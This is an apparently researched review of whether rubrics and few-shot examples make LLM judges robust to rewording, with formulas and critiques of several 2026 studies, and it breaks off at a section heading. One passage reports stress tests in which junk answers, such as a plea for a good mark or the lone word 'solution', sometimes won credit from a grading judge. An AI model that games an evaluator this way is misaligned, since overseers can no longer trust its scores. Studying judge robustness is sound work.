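# Do Rubrics and Few-Shot Examples Make LLM Judges Robust to Rewording?

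## LLM judges and the parts of a judging prompt

An LLM judge is a large language model whose prompt asks for a verdict on a text: a score, a label such as "yes" or "correct", or a preference for one text over another. The text usually comes from another language model but can come from any writer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and used it to compare chat assistants on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii. Such requests have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive. GPT-4, as the judge, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as one human matched another.

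LLM judges are now used for more than comparing chatbots. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, mention preference labelling and reward modelling, two steps by which developers train a model on signals about which outputs are better. Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, describe judges as gates in software development. For example, a feature that writes summaries might ship only if its coherence score reaches 4. A single point can then decide the release, so it matters a lot whether that point came from the summary or from the wording of the judging prompt.

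### Scoring one text and choosing between two

A judge that scores (pointwise judging) gets one text and a set of labels, often the numbers 1 to 5. A judge that chooses (pairwise judging) gets two texts and returns A, B or sometimes a tie. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds a listwise form for more than two candidates.

Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between the first two. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten chatbots to 4,950 for a hundred. Single scores avoid this, but they can miss small differences between two good answers and are likely to change more than pairwise results when the judge model is replaced. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging dominates in collecting preferences for training, while reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students need scores because each number has to be meaningful on its own.

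Rubrics matter most for scoring, because the meaning of a "4" for coherence depends on the prompt or the model's training. In a pairwise prompt, "A" means that the first text is better, which needs no long explanation. A pairwise prompt can still include criteria ("prefer the response with fewer factual errors"), but it has no score levels to describe.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested both kinds of judging, using a yes/no question about factual accuracy, a 1–5 rating of coherence, and two tasks that ask for a choice between A and B. The coherence rating lost the most agreement when they reworded the instruction, so its prompt is a good one to break into parts.

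Coherence is how well the sentences of a text fit together and build on one another. Most of the data come from the benchmark *SummEval* (2020), which contains 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers read the article and scored each summary from 1 to 5 for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) prints one of these summaries in full. The article was about a football player, Andros Townsend, but the summary says that the pundit Paul Merson came on as a late substitute, and it ends by inviting the reader to click for Arsenal news. The experts gave it 2, 1 and 1 for coherence.

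### One prompt in four versions

A prompt that asks a judge for such a rating can have six parts.

| Part | Its job | Wording in a coherence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Names the task and the form of the reply | "Rate how coherent the news summary is. Reply with the number only." |
| Labels | List the verdicts the judge may return | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Criteria | Name what to look at | "Check whether each sentence builds on the one before." |
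| Level descriptions | State what each label means | "3: A thread is visible, but it breaks once or twice." |
| Few-shot examples | Show sample texts with their correct scores | A short summary followed by "Score: 2" |
| Text to be judged | Supplies the item | The new summary |

The rubric text consists of the criteria and the level descriptions, which can come from different sources. Haldar and colleagues, for example, took their criteria word for word from the SummEval definitions but wrote the five level descriptions themselves.

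Here is the prompt with a bare scale. The braces mark the slot for the text to be judged.

```
Rate how coherent the news summary is, from 1 (incoherent)
to 5 (fully coherent). Reply with the number only.

Summary to rate: {summary}
```

With level descriptions:

```
Rate how coherent the news summary is, from 1 (incoherent)
to 5 (fully coherent). Reply with the number only.

1: The sentences have no visible connection.
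2: Several sentences are out of order or unrelated to their neighbours.
3: The sentences follow a visible line of thought, but it breaks once or twice.
4: The order makes sense, but one connection between sentences is weak.
5: Each sentence builds on the last, and the whole reads as one account.

Summary to rate: {summary}
```

With two scored examples:

```
Rate how coherent the news summary is, from 1 (incoherent)
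to 5 (fully coherent). Reply with the number only.

Example summary: Engineers found cracks in the Mill Street bridge on
Monday. The council closed it the same day. Buses will take the ring
road until repairs finish in May.
Score: 5

Example summary: Buses will take the ring road. The bridge opened in
1931. Engineers found cracks on Monday. The mayor cycles to work.
Score: 2

Summary to rate: {summary}
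```

With both:

```
Rate how coherent the news summary is, from 1 (incoherent)
to 5 (fully coherent). Reply with the number only.

1: The sentences have no visible connection.
2: Several sentences are out of order or unrelated to their neighbours.
3: The sentences follow a visible line of thought, but it breaks once or twice.
4: The order makes sense, but one connection between sentences is weak.
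5: Each sentence builds on the last, and the whole reads as one account.

Example summary: Engineers found cracks in the Mill Street bridge on
Monday. The council closed it the same day. Buses will take the ring
road until repairs finish in May.
Score: 5

Example summary: Buses will take the ring road. The bridge opened in
1931. Engineers found cracks on Monday. The mayor cycles to work.
Score: 2

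Summary to rate: {summary}
```

None of the four contains the criteria line. If the criteria line and the level descriptions were added together, nobody could tell which one had changed a verdict.

The bare scale briefly describes 1 and 5. It leaves 2, 3 and 4 undefined, as do all five coherence instructions in *JudgeSense*. The level descriptions define every label in words, which might make the meaning of a "3" depend less on how the instruction is phrased. The examples show only a 5 and a 2, so the judge has to infer what the other three labels mean. A prompt with both descriptions and examples can contradict itself if an example scored 2 fits the description of a 3.

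Real prompts can combine these parts and add others. The coherence prompt of Haldar and colleagues also contains the source article and a list of steps to follow, and its level descriptions run from 5 down to 1. The shorter rubric in *Information Satisfaction* (2026) gives each level one line and runs from 1 up to 5. Vasava and Jiang combined a rubric with examples for one of their judges, Prometheus, a small model tuned for evaluation by its developers. Their prompt shows five articles with summaries, one for each score. The rubric covers accuracy and completeness and describes only the highest and lowest scores. They added the examples because Prometheus did not otherwise reliably put the rating first in its reply. Examples can therefore help control the format of a reply, apart from showing what each score means.

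Some prompts also include a reference answer, which is a good answer to the question that the judged text answers. A reference answer with a score resembles a few-shot example, but a few-shot example normally concerns a different question or article.

The verdict also depends on how the researcher reads it off. The simple way is to take the number that the model writes. Haldar and colleagues instead took the probabilities that the model assigned to the five tokens "1" to "5" as its next output, rescaled them to sum to one, and computed the expected score

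$$\sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot P(s),$$

which they rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for 3, 0.45 for 4 and 0.05 for 5. The expected score is 3.55, and the verdict is 4, although 3 is the likeliest single label. Now suppose that a different phrasing gives 0.55, 0.41 and 0.04. The expected score falls to 3.49 and the verdict to 3. The model's output has hardly moved, yet at a release gate of 4 the first phrasing passes the summary and the second fails it.

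### What a rewording can change

A rewording is a change of words intended to leave the meaning of the request alone. It can hit any part of the prompt, and "robust to rewording" means little until one knows which part:

- **The instruction.** "Rate how coherent the news summary is" becomes "How well does the news summary hang together?"
- **The labels.** The numbers 1 to 5 become the letters E to A.
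- **The rubric text.** "The order makes sense, with one weak link" becomes "The sequence is logical apart from one loose connection".
- **The examples.** "The council closed it the same day" becomes "That same day the council shut it", and the score stays at 5.
- **The judged text.** "Police arrested two men on Friday" becomes "On Friday officers arrested two men".

Published experiments change different parts of the prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues change the instruction and keep the item byte-for-byte identical. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) also rewords the instruction. In one pair of prompts, one version asks whether a response is "understandable" and the other asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compares a standard rubric with one that lists the criteria in reverse order and one that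 paraphrases them. The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) keeps the instruction unchanged and paraphrases or reformats the response being judged.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, split the prompt into a task description, the item, optional reference answers with scores, and a rubric. They held the item fixed, replaced the numeric score labels with letters or Roman numerals, and reordered the level descriptions. The parts of their prompt are not fully separable, because an instruction that asks for "an integer between 1 and 5" has to change when the labels become letters. A test of new labels is therefore to some extent also a test of a new instruction.

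There is no reason to expect one remedy to work equally well against all five. Level descriptions could plausibly make a judge more consistent when only the instruction changes, because the descriptions stay the same. Rewording the descriptions removes that protection, and a longer rubric has more text to reword. Examples have the same weakness because they can be reworded too.

### A robustness test that leaves the prompt alone

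In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), Deng, Farber and colleagues tested robustness, but their test was far from a test of prompt wording. They used Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, to grade short answers to science questions. The prompt gave the question, a reference answer, the student's answer and a list of labels. Despite the paper's title, the printed template has no descriptions of the levels, only short labels. In the five-label version, 0 stands for correct, 1 for contradictory, 2 for partially correct or incomplete, and so on.

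To test robustness, they used a software library to alter the students' answers. It swapped in synonyms, added typos, stray hyphens or filler words, imitated the errors of a text scanner, or paraphrased the answer. They then compared the judge's grades with the human labels. Paraphrases and stray hyphens made almost no difference or helped slightly. Typos, scanner errors and filler words lowered the judge's performance, and synonyms lowered it most.

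Surprisingly, replacing single words with synonyms lowered accuracy more than paraphrasing the answer did. Two examples from Deng and colleagues suggest why. In the first, a student correctly wrote that "the motor will go on". The software changed this to "the alarm will go off", and the judge correctly marked the new answer wrong. In the second, the software turned a sound answer about the hardness of topaz into near-gibberish. The judge rejected that too, but falsely explained that the student had named quartz. At least some of the drop therefore reflects answers that had become worse, though two examples are too few to show how much. The measure is also indirect, because accuracy against human labels can stay the same while individual grades change in both directions.

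In their other experiments, accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. They also ran the judge ten times per answer and kept only grades on which enough runs agreed. Raising the agreement threshold increased five-label accuracy from 59.3% to 64.1% but reduced the share of answers that received a grade from 92.8% to 54%. When they replaced answers with fixed strings, such as a plea for a good mark, the judge rejected more than 90% of them, but the word "solution" alone still earned full or partial credit 9.6% of the time. In one such case, the judge justified the credit by citing an explanation about equal masses that the answer did not contain.

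A school would want to know all this before using such a grader. But none of the study's experiments reword the instruction, so a judge could do well on all of them and still change its marks when a teacher phrases the request differently.

### Rewording cost

An LLM judge may give different verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so measuring the effect of wording requires accounting for that variation. Repeat agreement is the share of items that get the same verdict when the identical prompt runs twice. The rewording effect is repeat agreement minus agreement across two wordings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate coherence, its verdicts matched on 99.8% of repeats and 79.2% of reworded pairs, a rewording effect of 20.6 percentage points.

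They used scales without level descriptions or scored examples. It is still unknown whether adding either or both would make judges more robust to rewording, and to which kinds. An addition that helps when the instruction changes may do nothing when the labels or the rubric text change.

A low rewording cost would not show that a judge is responsive or that it agrees with human raters. Responsiveness is how often a judge's verdict changes when the quality of the text or the meaning of the rubric actually changes. A verdict sometimes should change, as the alarm in the physics answer shows. A judge that gave every summary a 3 would have a rewording cost of zero in all four versions of the prompt.

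## How sensitivity to wording is measured, and how large it is

Measuring a rewording cost takes at least three runs over the same items: one with each wording and one that repeats a prompt exactly. Let $v_i(w)$ be the verdict on item $i$ under wording $w$, and $v'_i(w)$ the verdict when the identical prompt runs again. Over $n$ items, agreement across two wordings is

$$A_{\text{word}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[v_i(w_1) = v_i(w_2)\right],$$

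where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two verdicts match and 0 when they differ. Repeat agreement compares two runs of one wording:

$$A_{\text{rep}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[v_i(w_1) = v'_i(w_1)\right].$$

The rewording cost is

$$C = A_{\text{rep}} - A_{\text{word}}.$$

Bellibatlu and colleagues call agreement across wordings the Judge Sensitivity Score, although a high score means low sensitivity. Their tables show a loss of agreement as a negative number. This report reverses the sign of all these figures, so a positive number means that rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did.

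No correct answer enters any of these formulas, so agreement with human raters needs a separate test.

### Why repetition has to be subtracted

Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely next token. This should make its replies repeatable, but small differences in how a provider's servers process requests can still change a reply.

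*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much verdicts vary without any rewording. Two small OpenAI models chose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for the task. At temperature zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the variation may come from order rather than chance. The answers were also close in quality, which makes verdicts more likely to vary.

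Yagubyan then wrote a second judging prompt and tried both on ten tasks, with 20 runs each. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and task. In the main experiment, a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time, so chance alone probably does not explain these differences, though 20 combinations is a very small sample. A researcher who had run each prompt only once could not have separated the effect of wording from chance.

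### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting the noise creates a problem of its own. Two judges from the coherence task of Bellibatlu and colleagues show it:

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Rewording cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one of two versions tested) | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.002 |

Llama and DeepSeek each changed their scores on close to a third or more of reworded prompts. The measured effect of rewording is among the largest in the study for Llama but among the smallest for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's scores changed just as often when the prompt stayed the same.

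A little algebra shows why this happens. For a single item, let $p_k$ be the probability that the judge returns label $k$ under the first wording, and $q_k$ the probability under the second. Two independent runs of the first wording match with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, two runs of the second with probability $\sum_k q_k^2$, and one run of each with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Averaging repeat agreement over both wordings gives the expected cost:

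$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k^2 - \sum_k p_k q_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

Suppose a steady judge always gives a summary 4 under the first wording and 3 under the second. Its measured sensitivity is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$. A noisy judge gives 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, and the rewording swaps the two probabilities, so its measured sensitivity is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^2 + 0.2^2) = 0.04$. The rewording changes the most likely score from 4 to 3 for both judges, but the steady judge's measured sensitivity is 25 times as large.

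More generally, if half of a judge's replies became random draws that ignored the prompt, every difference $p_k - q_k$ would halve and the cost would fall to a quarter. A low cost is therefore evidence of robustness only if repeat agreement is high. The same is true of experiments that reverse or relabel the scale.

The formula also shows that the expected loss from rewording is never negative, and that it is zero only if the rewording leaves every probability unchanged, which hardly any rewording does. A loss "significantly different from zero" therefore mostly shows that the experiment was large enough to detect it, so the important result is the size of the loss.

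The same model can look more stable in a noisier setting. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time through an agent harness, software that sends a model its tasks in batches and hides the temperature setting. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The gap between the two therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, although a user of the harness would see far more scores change.

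### Agreement that luck would produce

Verdicts can also match by luck, especially when a judge uses one label most of the time. Take a judge that answers YES to 90% of items and NO to the rest. Even if the two wordings had nothing to do with each other, its answers would match on

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82,$$

or 82% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much of the distance between lucky agreement $A_e$ and perfect agreement the observed agreement $A_o$ covers:

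$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

If chance agreement is 0.82 and the judge's answers match on 91% of items, kappa is $(0.91 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.5$. For a judge that says YES half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, so the same 91% match gives a kappa of 0.82.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two sets of verdicts. If a judge gives a summary a 4 under four wordings of the prompt and a 3 under a fifth, six of the ten possible pairs of scores match. Fleiss' kappa averages this share over all items, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is estimated from how often each label occurs overall.

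Both kappas penalize a change from 4 to 3 as much as a change from 5 to 1. A weighted version increases the penalty with the distance between the two scores, usually in proportion to its square.

A repeat run is still needed alongside kappa. Kappa corrects for agreement due to chance, while subtracting the repeat run's disagreement corrects for verdicts that would have changed without any rewording. Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If a judge says YES to 95% of texts under both wordings and keeps its verdict on 90% of them, its kappa is slightly below zero, because chance alone would give 90.5% agreement. Kappa is undefined for a judge that always returns the same label, because the formula divides zero by zero.

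### Twenty-five judges on four tasks

The benchmark of Bellibatlu and colleagues contains 880 items: 250 statements to check for factual accuracy, 250 summaries to rate for coherence, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance to a medical query, and 130 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. Each task has five instructions, and every item appears under two of them. Each of the two prompts is also run a second time unchanged. In the two comparison tasks, each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that always answers A cannot look accurate.

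The instructions contain no level descriptions or scored examples, so the coherence results concern a bare scale.

The 25 judges come from eight vendors. None is from OpenAI, and several flagship models were too expensive to include. All but one ran at temperature zero. The averages exclude results with repeat agreement below 0.90, so that noisy judges are not mistaken for stable ones. This removed 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task, six of them on coherence.

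| Task | Labels | Judges averaged | Mean rewording cost | Mean cost with noisy results included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | 0.158 |
| Factuality | YES, NO | 24 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Preference | A, B | 20 | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| Relevance | A, B | 24 | 0.034 | 0.039 |

The 0.90 threshold for repeat agreement is open to objection because repeat agreement is part of the sensitivity measure. Excluding low values tends to raise the average, as it did for coherence. The threshold was chosen after a pilot run in which a wrong setting had lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hidden the whole effect. The last column shows that the choice of threshold makes little difference to the overall results.

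Bellibatlu and colleagues counted an effect below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice. Seven of their 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, which probably share training data and methods, so their results provide less evidence than seven independent ones would. The researchers therefore grouped the judges by vendor when they calculated the uncertainty. All four averages reliably exceed the threshold if the judges are treated as independent, but only coherence and factuality do when the judges are grouped by vendor. The researchers set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results, and with a threshold of 0.05 only coherence would have passed.

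For coherence, rewording the instruction changes the scores of about 18 more summaries in 100 than rerunning the same prompt does (a difference of 0.181). Across the 25 judges, the median share of exact matches was 0.760 and the median distance-weighted kappa was 0.820, which suggests that a typical change moves the score by only one point.

Part of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from the scale. A five-label scale has four boundaries where a slight shift can change the verdict, compared with one on a two-label scale. When the coherence scores were grouped into "4 or higher" and "3 or lower", the mean rate of extra verdict changes from rewording, compared with a rerun, fell from 0.181 to 0.074, only about 1.3 times the rate for factuality. For a release gate at 4, this means rewording the instruction would change the pass or fail decision for about 7 more summaries in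 100 than a rerun would. A different cut-off might give a different number.

Sensitivity to wording also varied by judge. Among the judges with high repeat agreement, it ranged on coherence from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Model size predicted sensitivity poorly. Of three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the 14-billion model was the least sensitive on relevance and the 32-billion model was the most sensitive.

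### What went wrong in the first version

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, reported very different results. It tested nine judges on 494 pairs of prompts and did not subtract repeat noise. One of the five factuality instructions asked whether a response contained errors, so NO under that wording meant the same as YES under the others. The scoring counted a judge as inconsistent if it answered correctly under both that wording and another. All nine judges had an agreement of about 0.63, and correcting for the reversed question raised this to about 0.9.

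The comparison tasks had a different flaw. The better text always came first, and eight of the nine judges answered A every time, which gave them an agreement of 1.000. These data can't show whether the judges read the texts.

Even the coherence figures changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, agreement was 0.992 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.389 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the current version, which uses new instructions, the figures are 0.828 and 0.688. The current version also withdraws a claim, based on three judges from one vendor, that the task matters more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the two matter about equally.

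These corrections make the current results more credible, but they also show how much measured sensitivity depends on the particular prompts used. Five instructions per task are still a small sample of the ways people might phrase a request.

### Five wordings in Prompt Lottery

Subasic and colleagues tested more kinds of judging with fewer models. They combined 12 datasets with six families of judging prompts to get 33 configurations. They ran each configuration on five judge models at a temperature close to zero, using five wordings of the prompt (the original and four variants written by Claude 3 Opus), for 825 conditions in total.

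They compared the results with two baselines. In the first, each model judged 100 samples five times with a fixed prompt, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. In the second, ten freelance annotators scored 650 items under the different wordings, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. The table that lists the judge models separately gives these averages across the five wordings:

| What the judge assessed | Labels | Mean Fleiss' kappa | Lowest and highest model |
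|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is supported by the evidence | 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| Answer is correct | 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| Answer has the same content as a reference | 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| Reply is interesting | Yes, No | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
| Reply is specific | Yes, No | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Reply is understandable | Yes, No | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| General quality, MT-Bench prompt | 1 to 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.42 |
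| Quality of a dialogue reply | Yes, No | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.41 |

The overall average in the same table is 0.40, but the paper's text reports a fall from 0.89 to 0.24. The text also gives 0.214 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for the others, whereas the table's rows average about 0.34 and 0.46. The lower numbers may include disagreement between judge models, since a figure in the paper describes its results as covering both models and prompts. That would make them unsuitable for measuring the effect of rewording. The table's values are safer to use because they compare each model only with itself.

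Even a fall from 0.89 to 0.40 is large, but the fixed-prompt baseline comes from 100 samples per model, while Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the prompts for every item and task. The baseline also depends heavily on temperature. At a temperature of 0.7, five identical runs had a kappa of only 0.39, about the same as five different wordings at a temperature near zero. A judge run at 0.7 may therefore vary as much when a prompt is repeated as when it is reworded.

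On the yes/no tasks, the verdict from the original prompt matched the majority verdict across the five wordings in 94.7% of cases, yet the kappas are low. This can happen when most items get the same label, for example because most chatbot replies are understandable. A low kappa then means that the judge is unreliable at picking out the few exceptions, even though most of its verdicts stay the same.

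### When a rewording changes the ranking

Changed verdicts might matter little if a researcher only wants to know which of several models is best, because random changes up and down should cancel out with enough items. Subasic and colleagues tested this by having one judge model score four other models under each of the five wordings.

How much the wording changed the rankings depended on the task. For general quality on a set of everyday dialogues, the four models kept the same order under every wording. For the correctness of answers to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, models changed position in 43.3% of the comparisons. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. For summary quality, models changed position in 40% of the comparisons.

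Surprisingly, correctness was among the tasks with the highest kappa, and general quality among those with the lowest. A plausible explanation is that the four models being ranked were closer in performance on some tasks than on others. The closer they are, the fewer changed verdicts it takes to reorder them. The ranking test used only 100 samples per task, repeated for three subsets, so small differences between models would be hard to measure under any wording. The ranking results also lack a fixed-prompt control, which would have shown how often the order changes by chance.

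### Combining several wordings

If no single wording is reliable, an evaluator can use several and combine the verdicts. Subasic and colleagues tried this on three datasets with public human scores. They measured the Pearson correlation between the combined scores and the human ones, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five wordings | Label with more than half the votes | Same, with the average where no label has more than half |
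|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The paper recommends using the label that gets more than half the votes across the five wordings. But this method seems to leave out every item where no label wins a majority, and those are probably the hardest items. On tasks with more than two labels, only 58.73% of cases had a majority label. In the last column, which includes all items, majority voting has no advantage over a simple average on two of the three datasets. For a user who needs a score for every text, averaging looks at least as good.

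A more serious problem is that Subasic and colleagues did not compare their method with an equal number of repeated calls using a single wording, as they acknowledge. Five wordings require five calls to the judge, so part of the gain may come from judging more often. Yagubyan found that repetition alone makes a verdict more dependable. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time.

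Averaging over different wordings may still help, because repeating one prompt at a temperature near zero mostly returns the same score, including any error its wording causes. Averaging can reduce such errors as long as the wordings do not all push the score in the same direction.

To save money, the paper also uses a small classifier to predict which verdicts need the extra calls. It estimates that the classifier reduces the average number of calls from five to 1.99. This assumes that 69% of all items can skip the extra calls, but 69% is the classifier's success rate on stable items only. The classifier sends about 85% of unstable items for extra calls, and many items are unstable on scales with more than two labels. For those scales, the same figures imply an average closer to three calls.

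### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of language models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from how the answers are scored. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers in two ways.

Studies usually score answers mechanically. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. For open questions, it may count the words an answer shares with the correct one, so that "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the expected answer is "50 years". A new template can change the form of an answer without making it wrong, and mechanical scoring may then give it a lower score.

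Hua and colleagues replaced these methods with an LLM judge that saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. On the multiple-choice benchmark ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the mechanical scoring already handled equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same result. This supports the claim that rigid scoring caused the variation elsewhere.

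The results of their human check were more mixed. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, while for the other 27%, correctness varied with the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it varied for 48%. These shares are not comparable with the rate of change between two wordings, because 12 templates give an answer more chances to change. But they show that individual answers can change even when average accuracy is steady.

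The experiment also does not show how sensitive the judge itself is to rewording. The 12 templates reworded the question for the model under test, while the judge's instruction stayed the same apart from small adjustments for each benchmark. Swapping Gemini 2.0 Flash for GPT-4o-mini as the judge made little difference, but this changed the model, not the wording. The judge's task was also easy, since it only had to compare an answer with a known correct one.

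Bellibatlu and colleagues draw the same distinction between a model that solves a task and one that labels someone else's answer. Their data are also evidence against the scoring argument. On coherence, 20 of the 25 judges returned a readable score every time, and the other five failed to in at most 0.8% of cases. Because almost every reply was a clear number from 1 to 5, misread replies cannot explain an average drop of 0.181.

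The argument does apply to one result from Bellibatlu and colleagues. The measured effect of rewording on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.158 for relevance, far above the average for that task. The program could not read 32.7% of the model's replies under one set of instructions and 12.2% under the other, and it counted unreadable replies as disagreement. The model also declined to answer about a quarter of these medical items. Bellibatlu and colleagues rightly do not treat this result as evidence about wording. Anyone who measures the effect of rewording should therefore report unreadable replies and refusals separately for each wording.

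### Do the two wordings ask the same thing?

All these measures assume that the two prompts ask for the same judgement. If they do not, a changed verdict may be correct.

In their first version, Bellibatlu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each pair of prompts was equivalent. It approved 494 of 500 pairs, including most of those with the reversed factuality question. This mistake is easy to make because "Is this accurate?" and "Does this contain errors?" are about the same thing, even though they need opposite answers.

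The current version uses a program to check simpler properties: both prompts must allow the same answers, neither may reverse the meaning of YES and NO, and both must name the quality to be judged. The 40 pairs of instructions have no accepted ratings of equivalence from humans or models. A check with models was discarded as circular because the models had seen how the pairs were made. The paper instead prints all the instructions and calls their equivalence an assumption. This assumption is easy to accept for coherence, because all five instructions use the word "coherence" or "coherent" and define the ends of the scale in the same way. For factuality, it depends on "accurate" and "factually correct" meaning the same thing.

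Subasic and colleagues checked their prompts more extensively, but their prompts differ more. Three language models rated the similarity of the wordings at 79% to 84%, and a program that compares the meaning of sentences gave an average of 0.93 out of 1. Three people rated how far each pair of prompts required the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. The printed prompts show why these scores don't guarantee equivalence.

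The original MT-Bench prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as factors for the judge to consider. One variant lists coherence and informativeness, another accuracy and completeness, and a third clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A clearly written answer with a factual error could reasonably score higher under the clarity prompt than under the accuracy prompt. By the definitions used here, these prompts have different criteria, so a judge that follows them should sometimes change its score. The low kappa of 0.28 for this task therefore does not measure rewording alone.

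The human baseline only partly settles this question. If people give similar scores under all five wordings, the differences between the wordings cannot matter much to them. But the only prompts the paper labels as part of the user study ask how much information an answer shares with a reference answer. If the human kappa of 0.80 comes from those prompts, it doesn't show how people would respond to the MT-Bench prompts. It would then be fairest to compare it with the models' kappa on the same shared-content task, which is still far lower at 0.39.

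Even in that task, the five wordings are not fully equivalent, because three describe only the scores 1 and 5 while two describe every score. All five wordings describe every score for correctness and support by evidence, the two tasks with the highest average kappas (0.47 and 0.69). This is consistent with the idea that describing every score makes judges steadier, but it is weak evidence, because checking an answer against evidence may be easier than rating how much content two answers share. A proper test would add the descriptions to a prompt and change nothing else.

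## Whether rubric text fixes the meaning of labels

The main case for adding level descriptions to a judging prompt is the anchoring argument, which has four steps:

1. A bare label is underspecified. "From 1 (incoherent) to 5 (fully coherent)" leaves open how flawed a summary has to be to get a 3.
2. The judge fills the gap from cues in the prompt, including the exact words of the instruction. "Hangs together" may suggest a lower standard than "coherent".
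3. Level descriptions supply the missing meaning. A 3 is now a summary whose line of thought breaks once or twice.
4. The judge then depends less on the other cues, so rewording the instruction should change fewer verdicts.

Bare labels clearly leave gaps in meaning, and incidental cues plausibly fill them, because people respond to such cues too. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) describes a 1991 survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from -5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. They took the negative numbers to mean the presence of an opposite quality rather than the absence of the one being rated.

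That experiment also casts doubt on the rest of the argument. Changing the numbers changed the answers even though the words at both ends of the scale stayed the same, so written meanings don't automatically cancel other cues. Level descriptions also need interpreting, since two readers can disagree about what counts as a break in a line of thought.

A simple model helps to show what a rubric could fix. Suppose that the judge forms an impression $x$ of a text's quality and compares it with four thresholds, $t_1$ to $t_4$, that separate the five labels. The verdict is

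$$v = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \mathbf{1}[x > t_k].$$

Suppose a judge's impression of a summary is 62 out of 100 and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 60, so the summary gets a 4. A rewording can turn this into a 3 by raising the threshold to 65 or by lowering the impression to 58. Criteria name what to look at, so they should mostly keep the impression stable, while level descriptions should mostly keep the thresholds stable. This distinction between impression and threshold is only a way to separate the two predictions, and a language model need not work like this internally.

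### An older version of the idea

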